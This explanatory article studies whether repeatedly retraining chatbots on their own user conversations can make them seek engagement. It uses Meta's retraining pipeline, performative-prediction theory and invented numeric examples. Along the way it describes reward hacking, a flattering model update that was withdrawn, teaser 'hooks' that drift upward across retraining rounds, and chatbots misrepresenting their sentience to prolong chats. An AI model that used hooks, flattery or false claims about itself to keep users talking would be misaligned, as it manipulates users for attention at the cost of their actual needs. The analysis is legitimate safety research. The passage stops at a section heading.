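# Can retraining on deployment conversations make a chatbot seek engagement?

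## How chatbots are retrained on their users' conversations

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and judgements about which answers are better. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists a further stage of evaluation and improvement after release.

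Developers retrain chatbots partly on deployment conversations, or logs, which are records of real users' exchanges with a released model, including what the users did next. The model's replies make up half of each conversation and influence what users write in the other half. If a model ends each reply with a question, for example, its logs will contain many users answering questions. When a developer trains a new model on those logs, releases it and repeats the process, the habits of one version can shape what the next one learns. The concern is that this loop might push a chatbot toward behaviour that keeps people talking, or brings them back, even though nobody at the company set engagement as the goal.

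### One cycle, step by step

Companies publish little about how they retrain chatbots on users' conversations, though Meta is a partial exception. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta retrains its social chatbots, the user-made characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta openly wanted these characters to be engaging, so they are a poor test of whether retraining can make a chatbot seek engagement by accident, but most of the process is standard.

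The cycle begins when Meta releases a new model and logs millions of users' exchanges with it. This is far more than Meta can train on, so software removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, prunes near-duplicate prompts and then adjusts the mix. For example, at least 10% of the samples must be opening turns, and no single character may supply more than 3% of the conversations.

Some research methods filter more bluntly, discarding every conversation in which the user did not write back. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, do this because such conversations contain no feedback to learn from. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, started with a public collection of about 20,000 real conversations, removed some 6,000 that consisted of one prompt and one reply,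 and trained on the remaining 14,000 or so. Both methods therefore exclude conversations in which the user left after getting a perfect first answer.

The filtered logs then need labels that indicate which replies were good. Paid annotators supply many of these labels. At Meta, annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they are, answer set questions about quality and rewrite weak replies. Google's reviewers assess whether Gemini's answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying help pages. Users also supply labels through user signals, which are any actions a developer can turn into a label, such as giving a thumbs-up, replying, retrying or keeping an edit.

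The user's next message can also be used to label replies. Wang and colleagues have a language model turn a complaint into explicit rules ("use a non-technical style") and rewrite the original reply to follow them. They store the rewrite as the better answer and the original as the worse one. Kleine Buening and colleagues use no labels. They show the model the user's follow-up and recompute the probability of each token in its earlier reply. Training then makes a token less likely if the follow-up lowered its probability and more likely if the follow-up raised it. For example, if a user asked for a bare yes or no and then complains about getting a full sentence, the surplus words become less likely.

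Training usually combines several methods. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the network so that each token of a chosen reply becomes more probable in the context of that conversation. As Wang and colleagues describe it, plain fine-tuning on logs fits the model to whatever distribution the logs have. Meta uses a more selective method called rejection sampling. For each logged prompt, models generate several candidate replies, a scoring model scores them, and the best one enters the training set if its score exceeds a threshold.

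The scoring model is a reward model: a second network, trained to predict a judgement or a user signal. To learn from rankings, Nie and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y in context x, the probability that a judge prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. A model of a user signal is simpler. Meta's p(continue), for instance, estimates the chance that the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Raw user behaviour was too noisy to serve as the main reward, so Meta ended up using p(continue) and a similar model for thumbs-up reactions only to help select fine-tuning examples.

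In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies to stored prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring replies more probable. A reward model only approximates what people want, so training can favour replies that score well in ways its designers did not intend, a failure known as reward hacking. The usual brake is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its basic form, training maximises

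average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model. The KL term is the average, over replies drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It equals zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as π assigns more probability to replies that are improbable under π_ref. β sets the weight of this penalty. Meta's reference is a running average of the model's initial and intermediate checkpoints, so the penalty slows the model's movement but does not limit how far it can eventually move.

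Engineers also care which model wrote the data. Data is on-policy when the model being trained produced it and off-policy when another model did. On-policy data shows the model's current mistakes, so Nie and colleagues rebuild their rejection-sampling set from the latest traffic with every update. This is good engineering, but it also tightens the feedback loop by making each model's training depend more closely on its immediate predecessor. The experiments of Kleine Buening and colleagues on real conversations had no such loop, because the researchers trained other models, only once, on logged replies that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written.

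Before release, a candidate model goes through offline tests, which at Meta include standard benchmarks, side-by-side human comparisons and reward-model scores. It then goes through an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions on live users. Meta typically gives the new model to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%, waits a week and compares the groups. It measures how regularly people use the chatbots, and how much they use them if they use them at all. Meta then releases the version it picks to everyone, and conversations with that version become the next logs. Meta released eight versions this way between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has run a cycle in about five hours.

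### Which companies train on consumer chats

Most large developers allow themselves to train on users' conversations. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly versions from May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because it comes from a notice in the interface of the company's Nova chatbot. In September 2026, Begeek's *Données personnelles* found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok all use conversations by default and offer privacy settings.

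Opt-out procedures differ by company. OpenAI turns data sharing on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and users can switch it off for new conversations only, according to *What if I want to keep my history on*. Google ties training to its Keep Activity setting. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it uses chats if the user allows it. King and colleagues still count Anthropic among the companies that train by default, because in 2025 it moved from asking users to opt in to requiring them to opt out. All three companies also offer a temporary or incognito mode whose chats they do not use to improve their models.

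Meta gives users less choice over whether their conversations are used for training. It lists interactions with its AI features among the sources of training data it adds on a rolling basis. PolitiFact found in November 2025 that users of Meta's chatbot could not opt out, although BGR reported that Meta had promised users in the European Union an objection form.

Among users who have opted out of training, only those who rate replies still contribute conversations. When a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation may be used for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google makes a similar exception for feedback sent with Keep Activity off, which can include the last 24 hours of chats. Business customers mostly stay outside the loop, since OpenAI and Anthropic handle their data under separate terms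 and OpenAI does not train on it unless the customer opts in.

These policies establish what the companies may do, but they contain little information about how many chats are used in training, at which stage, or with what labels. Those details could matter a great deal. Users' behavior influences the model much less directly when a developer uses logs only to find factual errors for annotators to correct than when it trains on whatever made people reply.

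### What counts as engagement-seeking

Engagement-seeking behaviour is model behaviour that lengthens conversations or brings users back more than its usefulness to them explains. This definition is based on effects and doesn't assume that the model has a wish or plan. A reader can apply it to a line in a reply by asking whether the user would have been worse off if the reply had left the line out or given its content straight away.

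Suppose someone asks for a letter demanding the return of a rental deposit, and the chatbot ends its reply with "Which country do you live in? The legal deadline depends on it." The question adds a turn to the conversation, but without the answer the letter may cite the wrong law. The question is not engagement-seeking, because its usefulness explains the extra turn.

Now suppose the chatbot writes the letter and adds, "There is one sentence that makes landlords pay up much faster. Want to know what it is?" This clearly meets the definition, because the teaser adds only a reason to reply. If such a sentence exists, the chatbot should have included it in the letter, which would have given the user the same benefit in one fewer turn.

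A routine offer, such as "I can make this shorter or more formal if you like," is harder to classify as either helpful or engagement-seeking. Some users will be glad of the reminder, and most will ignore it. The evidence has to come from rates rather than a single offer. If a new version of the chatbot makes these offers more often, and users accept them but discard the results, it is making more offers than are useful. If users keep the revised text, the additional offers are probably useful.

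Long answers, flattery and usefulness need to be measured separately from engagement-seeking. A long, thorough answer may end a conversation sooner. Flattery fits the definition of engagement-seeking when it brings users back, but telling a user that a flawed plan is perfect can end the conversation. Users also return to a chatbot because it is useful. Counts of messages or visits therefore cannot identify engagement-seeking without an independent measure of whether users got what they needed.

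### Three situations and one question

How worrying or surprising a rise in engagement-seeking behaviour would be depends on what the developer trained for. Some developers have an explicit engagement objective, a training target that directly rewards conversation length, continuation or return visits. Meta's social chatbots are an example, since Nie and colleagues state engagement as their goal. If a model trained this way learns to hold people's attention, the training has worked as intended.

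Other developers train on something correlated with engagement, such as thumbs-up ratings or annotators' preferences. Replies that please people in the moment may also keep them talking, even though this training doesn't directly reward longer conversations. The best-known failure of this kind of training is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew because the model had become too flattering.

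A developer can also fine-tune a chatbot on its past conversations with no target beyond imitating them. Pure cases are probably rare, because almost every pipeline filters its logs, and a filter can favour some behaviour even if no one intended it. For example, dropping all conversations without a follow-up can favour replies that prompt one.

For developers who train on a correlated target or on imitation alone, it is an open question whether repeated retraining on deployment conversations raises the rate of engagement-seeking behaviour above what the same training on fresh data would produce. Fresh data here means data whose content does not depend on the deployed model. Any retraining changes a model somewhat, so only the difference between the two rates can be attributed to the feedback loop.

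The strongest evidence that retraining on deployment conversations can make a chatbot seek engagement would come from an experiment that retrains two copies of one model by the same procedure for several generations, one on its own logs and the other on fresh data. Teasers and empty offers would have to become more common only in the copy trained on its own logs, with no matching gain for users. A deployed system could provide weaker evidence if an update trained on ratings made conversations longer while users' success at their tasks stayed flat or fell. Longer conversations alone would prove little, because people may be bringing harder problems. Successfully training a model to be engaging on purpose would also prove little, because it would show only that a model can learn the behaviour.

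To conclude that retraining on deployment conversations cannot make a chatbot seek engagement, researchers would need to run the same two-copy experiment over many generations, with realistic filters and users, and find no gap between the copies. Their measurements would also need to be sensitive enough to detect a teaser habit that they had planted deliberately.

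## What performative prediction says about repeated retraining

Like chatbots, some predictive models influence their own future training data. A bank that predicts a default charges a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely. A navigation app that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, which increases the traffic. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave such cases a common mathematical framework and gave the field its name. Most of the field's results concern models that predict outcomes rather than write text, so they apply only partly to chatbots. They do show precisely when repeated retraining converges and what kind of model it converges to.

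### Stable models and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes the data comes from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a map D, which depends on the model's parameters θ. D(θ) is the distribution of data that people generate after the developer deploys the model. For a chatbot, D(θ) would be the distribution of conversations that users have with it, including what they do next.

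A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ fits a data point z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

Retraining, which the theory calls repeated risk minimization, fits the next model to the data produced under the current one:

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ_current).

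In the second formula, the developer holds the data fixed while searching for the best θ. The search doesn't account for how people would respond to the new model, so the developer learns this only after releasing it.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces.

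Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin that has a mark X, either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μX is the coin's real bias and εθX is the effect of the prediction on the flip. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so θ settles at μ/(1 − ε). The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

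With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. For a coin marked +1, the stable model (θ = 0.25) correctly predicts a 75% chance of heads. The optimal model (θ = 0.33) predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin less random.

### When retraining converges, and to what

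Whether retraining converges depends on three constants. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The shift is measured as earth mover's distance, the least average distance data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β, unrelated to the penalty weight in the KL formula, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. The strong convexity γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum.

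Suppose two starting models differ by one unit. Their data then differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the two retrained models differ by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below one, every retraining brings the two closer together, and both end up at the same stable point. The condition for convergence is therefore

ε < γ/β.

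Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing. In their simplest example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. Successive versions of the model then alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever, because each version fits the outcomes produced under the previous one, and its release reverses those outcomes.

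Repeated retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found cases in which this bound is too loose to be informative. In one of them, the loss is −θz + θ²/2, and deploying θ makes every data point equal to 0.75θ. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each time, so it converges to zero. However, the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the stable model has a risk of 0 and the best models have a risk of −25. Retraining therefore converges to the worst available model, and nothing in the data it uses would reveal this.

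"Best" and "worst" here refer to the developer's loss. Neither definition includes the welfare of the people who generate the data, so even a performatively optimal model could be bad for them.

### Learning and steering

The coin shows that a model can lower its loss by changing the world as well as by fitting it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the founding paper, separate the two effects. Let φ be the current model and θ a candidate to replace it, and write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of θ on data from D. Then

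PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the candidate's loss on today's data, and lowering it is called learning. The bracket is how much the loss changes because deploying the candidate shifts the data, and lowering it is called steering. For example, a model that predicts whether users will reply can learn which messages get replies, or it can steer users into replying so regularly that they become easy to predict. If the developer's loss falls as users reply more, steering means getting more replies.

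Plain retraining optimises only the first term. It may well change users, but it does not select a candidate model for how that model would change them. This counts against the idea that retraining alone makes a chatbot manipulate its users to improve its score.

The protection disappears once a developer compares models after deployment. Methods for finding optimal models rely on such comparisons, for example by releasing slightly altered versions and observing which has the lowest loss on the data its deployment produces. An A/B test makes the same kind of comparison. If it measures how much people use each version, as Meta's does, any success in steering people towards more use counts in a version's favour.

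Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause with the actions open to it. Under regularity conditions, the firm can gain at most a constant times this power from steering. In a simple market model, personalisation raises performative power, and competition between two perfectly interchangeable services reduces it to zero. Chatbots personalise heavily, and a user with months of saved history may not find a rival interchangeable, so this model gives little reason to expect a chatbot firm's power to be small.

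### Hardt's stable signal

The condition ε < γ/β covers only weak feedback, and a popular product may influence its users strongly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens then. The central assumption is that the average outcome is a sum of two parts:

average outcome = a·s + b·f.

Here f is the deployed model's prediction and b is the strength of its influence on the outcome. The stable signal s does not depend on the model, and a is its strength. Hardt's example is a video site that predicts watch time. In this example, s might be a video's quality, and b·f arises because the site displays videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently, so people watch them for longer.

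Suppose the developer minimises squared error plus a penalty d·f² that discourages large predictions. For any one video, the best prediction v minimises (v − m)² + d·v², where m is the average outcome in the latest data. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = m/(1 + d), and therefore

f_next = (a·s + b·f)/(1 + d).

A fixed point f must satisfy (1 + d)·f = a·s + b·f, so f = a·s/(1 + d − b). Each retraining multiplies the gap to the fixed point by b/(1 + d), so the process converges only if |b| < 1 + d.

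With a = 1, b = 1.2 and no penalty, predictions that start at zero grow to 1, 2.2 and 3.64 times s, and reach about 26 times s after ten rounds. With a penalty of d = 0.5, each round multiplies the remaining distance to the final value by 0.8, and the predictions settle at s/0.3, or about 3.33 times s. As a measure of quality, these final predictions are more than three times too large, but the factor is the same for every video, so ranking by them gives exactly the same order as ranking by s.

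This result holds however weak the signal is compared with the model's influence. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, and concludes that retraining will still settle on quality eventually. But with b = 0.9 and no penalty, each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so halving the initial error takes about seven rounds, or more than half a year at Meta's pace of roughly one release a month.

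The penalty's effect also depends on what it pulls predictions towards. Hardt's penalty pulls them towards a fixed target, zero. If a penalty of the same strength pulled them towards the previous model instead, the update would be (a·s + (b + d)·f)/(1 + d). With b = 1.2 and d = 0.5, the multiplier would be 1.13, so predictions would still diverge, but more slowly. This variant is not in Hardt's paper, but it resembles a KL penalty whose reference model is updated during training, like the one Meta uses.

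Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a regularization penalty large enough to force convergence may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. Hardt's result avoids this problem when b is the same for everything, because the penalty then changes only the scale. When b varies, the penalty can also change the ranking.

### When one behaviour feeds back more than another

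Hardt also works out the case where feedback is uneven, meaning b differs between items. Each item then settles at its own point, a·s/(1 + d − b), and the final ranking can differ from the ranking by s.

An invented example, not from the paper, applies Hardt's formula to show what this could mean for a chatbot. A model scores two ways of ending a reply by how strongly users respond. One is a plain ending, and the other is a hook, such as the teaser about a sentence that makes landlords pay up. Let a = 1, with no penalty and both scores starting at zero. The plain ending has a stable signal of 1.0 and a feedback strength of 0.2. The hook has a weaker stable signal, 0.6, but a feedback strength of 0.7, perhaps because users who see many hooks learn that replying gets them the missing piece.

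| Retraining round | Plain ending | Hook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.52 |
| Limit | 1.25 | 2.00 |

The hook overtakes the plain ending in the third round and finishes well ahead, even though the part of users' response that doesn't depend on the model is weaker for the hook. Both scores converge, so a developer who checked only for instability would think the system was healthy.

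The hook overtakes the plain ending in the long run only if its feedback strength exceeds 0.52. If users grew tired of hooks, the feedback would be negative, and at −0.3 the hook would settle at 0.46. A penalty d above 0.45 also restores the original order, with the plain ending first. At d = 0.5, for example, the plain ending settles at 0.77 and the hook at 0.75. To choose such a penalty, a developer would need to know roughly how strong the feedback is, and a penalty just large enough to guarantee convergence might be too small to restore the order.

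Hardt shows that a developer could in principle measure the feedback. If the environment is constant, dividing one change in a prediction by the previous change gives b. The hook's score rises by 0.60 and then by 0.42, so b is 0.42/0.60, or 0.7. Subtracting the feedback from the score recovers the signal of 0.6. The method needs only three consecutive models, but it fails if users' tastes or the strength of the feedback change between releases, because the ratio then reflects those changes as well as the model's effect.

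Hardt's other remedy is to rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. If b is uniform, this recovers the ranking by s however strong the positive feedback is. Extending this result to uneven feedback requires that the feedback leave the direction of the stable signal unchanged. The two endings violate that requirement because the feedback favours one of them.

### Strong feedback, missing labels and slow users

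Other work from 2026 does not assume that people respond weakly and smoothly. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a single stable model becomes intractable in general almost as soon as εβ/γ exceeds one. The task is then as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even with a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly to the model.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this obstacle by allowing a mixture of models. Their result covers any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer runs such an algorithm and then serves each user a model chosen at random from all those it produced, the mixture is approximately stable, and the approximation improves the longer the algorithm runs. The result holds however people respond to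 the models. In the example where predictions flip between 0 and 1, refitting to all past data instead of the latest batch brings the predictions close to one half, which is also the optimal value.

The guarantee does not transfer easily to a commercial chatbot. It applies to the random mixture, while companies normally release their newest model to everyone. It also needs a convex loss, one with a single valley, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), constructs a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least 1/4. The same paper reduces the number of deployments needed for a stable mixture to roughly the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor, and proves that the worst case requires about that many when the accuracy target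 is strict. That bound offers no practical assurance for a language model with billions of parameters.

Fresh data, which comes from a source the model does not affect, helps in a more practical way. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that when a share w of the data is fresh, the convergence condition relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − w)β). If at least half the data in every round is fresh, retraining therefore tolerates at least twice the sensitivity. If the outside source itself drifts, retraining follows slow changes well but can perform badly under rapid ones.

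All of these results assume that the developer sees the outcomes, but most chatbot users never rate a reply, and some training methods discard conversations in which the user did not write back. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on cases with observed labels can misdirect the retraining and undermine the guarantee that it converges. The paper is about systems that observe outcomes only for the people they accept, but a chatbot that influences which users give feedback has a similar problem.

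The basic framework also assumes that users respond to each new model at once, but habits take time to change. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on both the current model and the previous state of the population. In one of their examples, the outcome equals 1 plus ε times its previous value plus ε times the prediction. Retraining diverges once ε exceeds one half, even though the usual condition for convergence allows any ε below 1. Each new model predicts that the last outcome will repeat, so that outcome affects the next one through both old habits and the new prediction, and every round multiplies changes by 2ε.

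Brown and colleagues prove that retraining still converges under a stricter condition. They also analyse a version in which the developer waits for the population to settle before each retraining. When different groups adjust at different speeds, this version takes about as many rounds of deployment but fewer retrainings. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves users little time to settle. Even Meta's week-long test could end before people have formed, or tired of, a habit of answering hooks.

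Slow adaptation also creates more opportunity for steering. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) designed an algorithm that accounts for gradual responses and minimises the performative loss directly. It outperformed earlier methods in their experiments. Ordinary retraining does not anticipate how the data will respond to the model, so a developer would have to add that capability.

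### What carries over to a chatbot

The closest match in a chatbot pipeline is a reward model such as Meta's p(continue), because it predicts whether the user will carry on. If its score influences how the chatbot writes, users respond to the new style, and their responses become the labels for the next reward model. Hardt shows that the same update rule can hold for yes-or-no outcomes like this one, with predictions measured in log-odds. Uneven feedback could therefore favour hooks in a reward model much as it does in the two-ending example.

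Hardt's assumptions fit the next step less well, when the chatbot trains against the score. Hardt allows deployment to change how often each kind of item appears, as long as no kind disappears. Reinforcement learning can make a style so rare that it almost vanishes from the logs. If a chatbot nearly stopped using plain endings, for example, there would be little evidence that users liked them, and the reward model could not correct its estimate. Hardt also assumes unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly, so the update rule leaves out the errors that real reward models make and that reinforcement learning can exploit. Fine-tuning a chatbot directly on logged text is a different process, for which Hardt has a separate result.

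The larger difficulty is that the stable signal might not represent quality. Hardt suggests that it might in the video example, but the mathematics requires only that it not depend on the deployed model. Many people may be inclined to answer a teaser out of curiosity, whichever model wrote it. If the label is whether the user replied, that inclination is part of the stable signal s, and retraining that converges on s would favor teasers. This is an inference from Hardt's definition, not a claim in the paper.

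In the two-ending example, suppose the hook's signal were 1.4 instead of 0.6 and neither ending had feedback. The hook would rank first after one round and stay there. Penalties and fresh data would not help, since fresh data from the same users would show the same appetite for hooks. A two-copy experiment comparing a model's own logs with fresh data might find no gap, with both copies using hooks. The cause would be the choice of label. A different label, such as whether the user kept the letter the chatbot wrote, would have a different stable signal.

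## When copying logged conversations causes drift

In the simplest form of retraining, a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on all its logged replies, without labels or filters. Because this procedure treats every reply the same, any drift towards engagement-seeking behaviour has to come from the copying itself.

### An ideal copy does not move

Hardt analyses this case for language models. Let c be a context, meaning the whole conversation so far. Q(y|c) is how often token y follows c in the logs, and P(y|c) is the probability that the new model gives it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, show that the fine-tuning loss splits into separate terms:

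loss = constant + sum over contexts c of n(c) · KL(Q(·|c) ‖ P(·|c)),

where n(c) is how often context c occurs. A learner with unlimited data and capacity can bring every KL term to zero at once by matching the logs in every context, so the weights n(c) make no difference to the result. They matter only to a learner that has to accept a worse fit in one context to get a better fit in another.

Because the old model wrote the logs, Q is the old model's distribution, and the ideal learner copies it. If the old model opened 20% of its conversations with a hook, the new one will too. Hooks may keep users talking and fill the logs with contexts from late in long conversations, but that changes only n(c), how often each context appears. Under pure copying, every model is therefore performatively stable, including one that already uses too many hooks. As in Hardt's other results, this requires every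 relevant context to appear in the data.

### How long conversations tilt a limited learner

Long conversations supply more training examples than short ones. If every turn counts equally, a style that is more common in long conversations makes up a larger share of the training data than of the conversations. This effect is called length-biased sampling. It also makes a survey of students overstate the typical class size, since large classes supply more respondents.

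An invented example shows how copying logged conversations could change a chatbot. Suppose it uses a hooking style in 20% of its conversations, and that these last 10 turns while the rest last 4. Of every 100 conversations, the 20 with hooks contribute 200 turns and the other 80 contribute 320, so hooks account for 38% of turns. Suppose also that the learner cannot distinguish contexts, so it learns one overall rate from equally weighted turns and then uses hooks in that share of its new conversations. Each retraining then multiplies the odds of hooking by 10/4.

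| Retraining round | Turns weighted equally | Conversations weighted equally | Turns weighted equally, half of them fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 38% | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 61% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 39% |
| Limit | 100% | 20% | 42% |

The example assumes that each conversation keeps one style, that users never tire of hooks, and that the two lengths stay the same. In the last column, half of each round's turns come from an outside source in which 20% of turns use hooks. This fresh data limits the drift but doesn't remove it. The rate would settle at 87% if only a tenth of the turns were fresh, and at 22% if nine-tenths were. The fresh data could have its own length bias. If it consisted of conversations with the original 20% hooking rate and the same lengths, 38% of its turns would contain hooks, and the rate in the last column would settle near 58%.

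Unlike this learner, a modern language model can distinguish an opening turn from a ninth turn and learn that hooks tend to follow hooks. But it uses the same weights in every context, so what it learns in one can change its behavior in others. Li and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning a model on mathematical solutions whose final answers they had corrupted. The model became more likely to give the corrupted answers to the training questions. On questions it had not trained on, it also became more likely to produce the reasoning that precedes the answer.

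Even weak spillover could add up over repeated retraining. If each round moved the model only a tenth of the way from its current hooking rate to the rate in the logged turns, hooking would rise from 20% to about 41% in ten rounds. How strong the spillover would be for a conversational style is unknown.

Weighting conversations equally stops the drift in the crude learner, but it would change an ideal learner's behavior. The opening turn of a 10-turn conversation that starts with a hook would get a weight of 1/10, while the opening turn of a 4-turn conversation without one would get 1/4. An ideal learner would open only 9% of conversations with a hook, down from 20%. Real networks fall between the two, so a developer cannot assume that either weighting is neutral.

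Developers use both weightings in practice. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its language model, describes fine-tuning that first weights all output tokens equally and then weights all conversations equally. NVIDIA added the second stage because single-stage training had made the model markedly worse at giving short outputs to long inputs. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), a report on another model, observes that long samples dominate training when tokens count equally, while weighting samples equally encourages brevity. Its compromise is to scale each sample's loss by the inverse square root of the sample's length. In the invented example, this would halve the speed of the crude learner's drift, because the odds of hooking would grow by a factor of 1.58 per round instead of 2.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that a similar choice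 in one line of code, which averages the loss, can decide whether a model learns to be concise or to ramble. All three works concern answer length, and none of them measured hooks.

Length bias can favour a behaviour only if it is associated with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) identifies several candidates in the logs of very heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or sentience also predicted longer conversations.

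These are correlations, and users who wanted a long romantic exchange may have prompted the behaviour themselves. Even so, a correlation is enough to over-represent the behaviour in one round of logs. But the drift would continue at the same pace only if the behaviour also lengthened conversations with the users who newly encounter it.

### When the logs are not faithful samples

Copying can also change a model if its logged replies do not match its own probabilities. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a set of photographs with twice as many nurses as doctors, in which the two look the same. A classifier that always picks the most likely label will call everyone a nurse, so the next classifier will train on data with too many nurses. A classifier that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities will preserve the original ratio.

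Taori and Hashimoto turn this into a bound. Each round adds m examples labelled by humans and k labelled by the current model to a growing pool. Suppose that a model's outputs never differ from its training data by more than δ on some measure of bias, and that this error does not grow as the pool does. The total shift then stays below

(m + k)/m · δ,

however many rounds there are. If models label 80% of the new examples, the limit is 5δ, and if they label half, it is 2δ.

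Their experiments show that drift depends heavily on δ. In the first, half of the images were of dogs, and the classifier reproduced that share closely. After 90 rounds, its share of dog predictions had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the added images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled 50%. In the second experiment, about 70% of the labels in a set of image categories were female, but the first model already predicted female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, it predicted female 97% of the time with 80% of the additions labelled by the model and 95% with 50%, so even having humans label half of the additions barely helped.

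The third experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences, with the model writing 80% of the new completions. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the likelier tokens, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the likeliest text overall. The increase with beam search exceeded the limit they had estimated from the first model's error. Toxicity did not rise with either method.

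Chatbots usually sample their replies, which favours stability, but developers can make the sampling more predictable by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature τ, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Li and colleagues show that an ideal learner trained at temperature 1 on text sampled at a lower temperature learns these sharper probabilities, and that repeated rounds sharpen them further. If a single token decided whether a reply contained a hook, the more common style would become more common with each round. Sampling at 0.7 would cut a 20% hooking rate to 12% after one round and 6% after two, while a 60% rate would rise to 64% and then 70%.

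Li and colleagues also tested a loop of this kind on mathematics, with no filter for correct answers. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on its own latest responses and another copy on new responses from the frozen original. They sampled both sets of responses at a temperature that rose from 0.6 to 1. The first copy later solved 65.0% of a standard set of problems on one try, and the second solved 40.7%. So a model can change substantially by training on its own unfiltered output, though here the change was an improvement. The researchers did not use or measure conversations with users.

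Taori and Hashimoto's bound does not cover length bias because they assume that inputs always come from the same distribution. That holds when a tagging model has no effect on which photographs people take, but a chatbot's replies influence what its users write next and how many turns follow.

### Model collapse and fresh data

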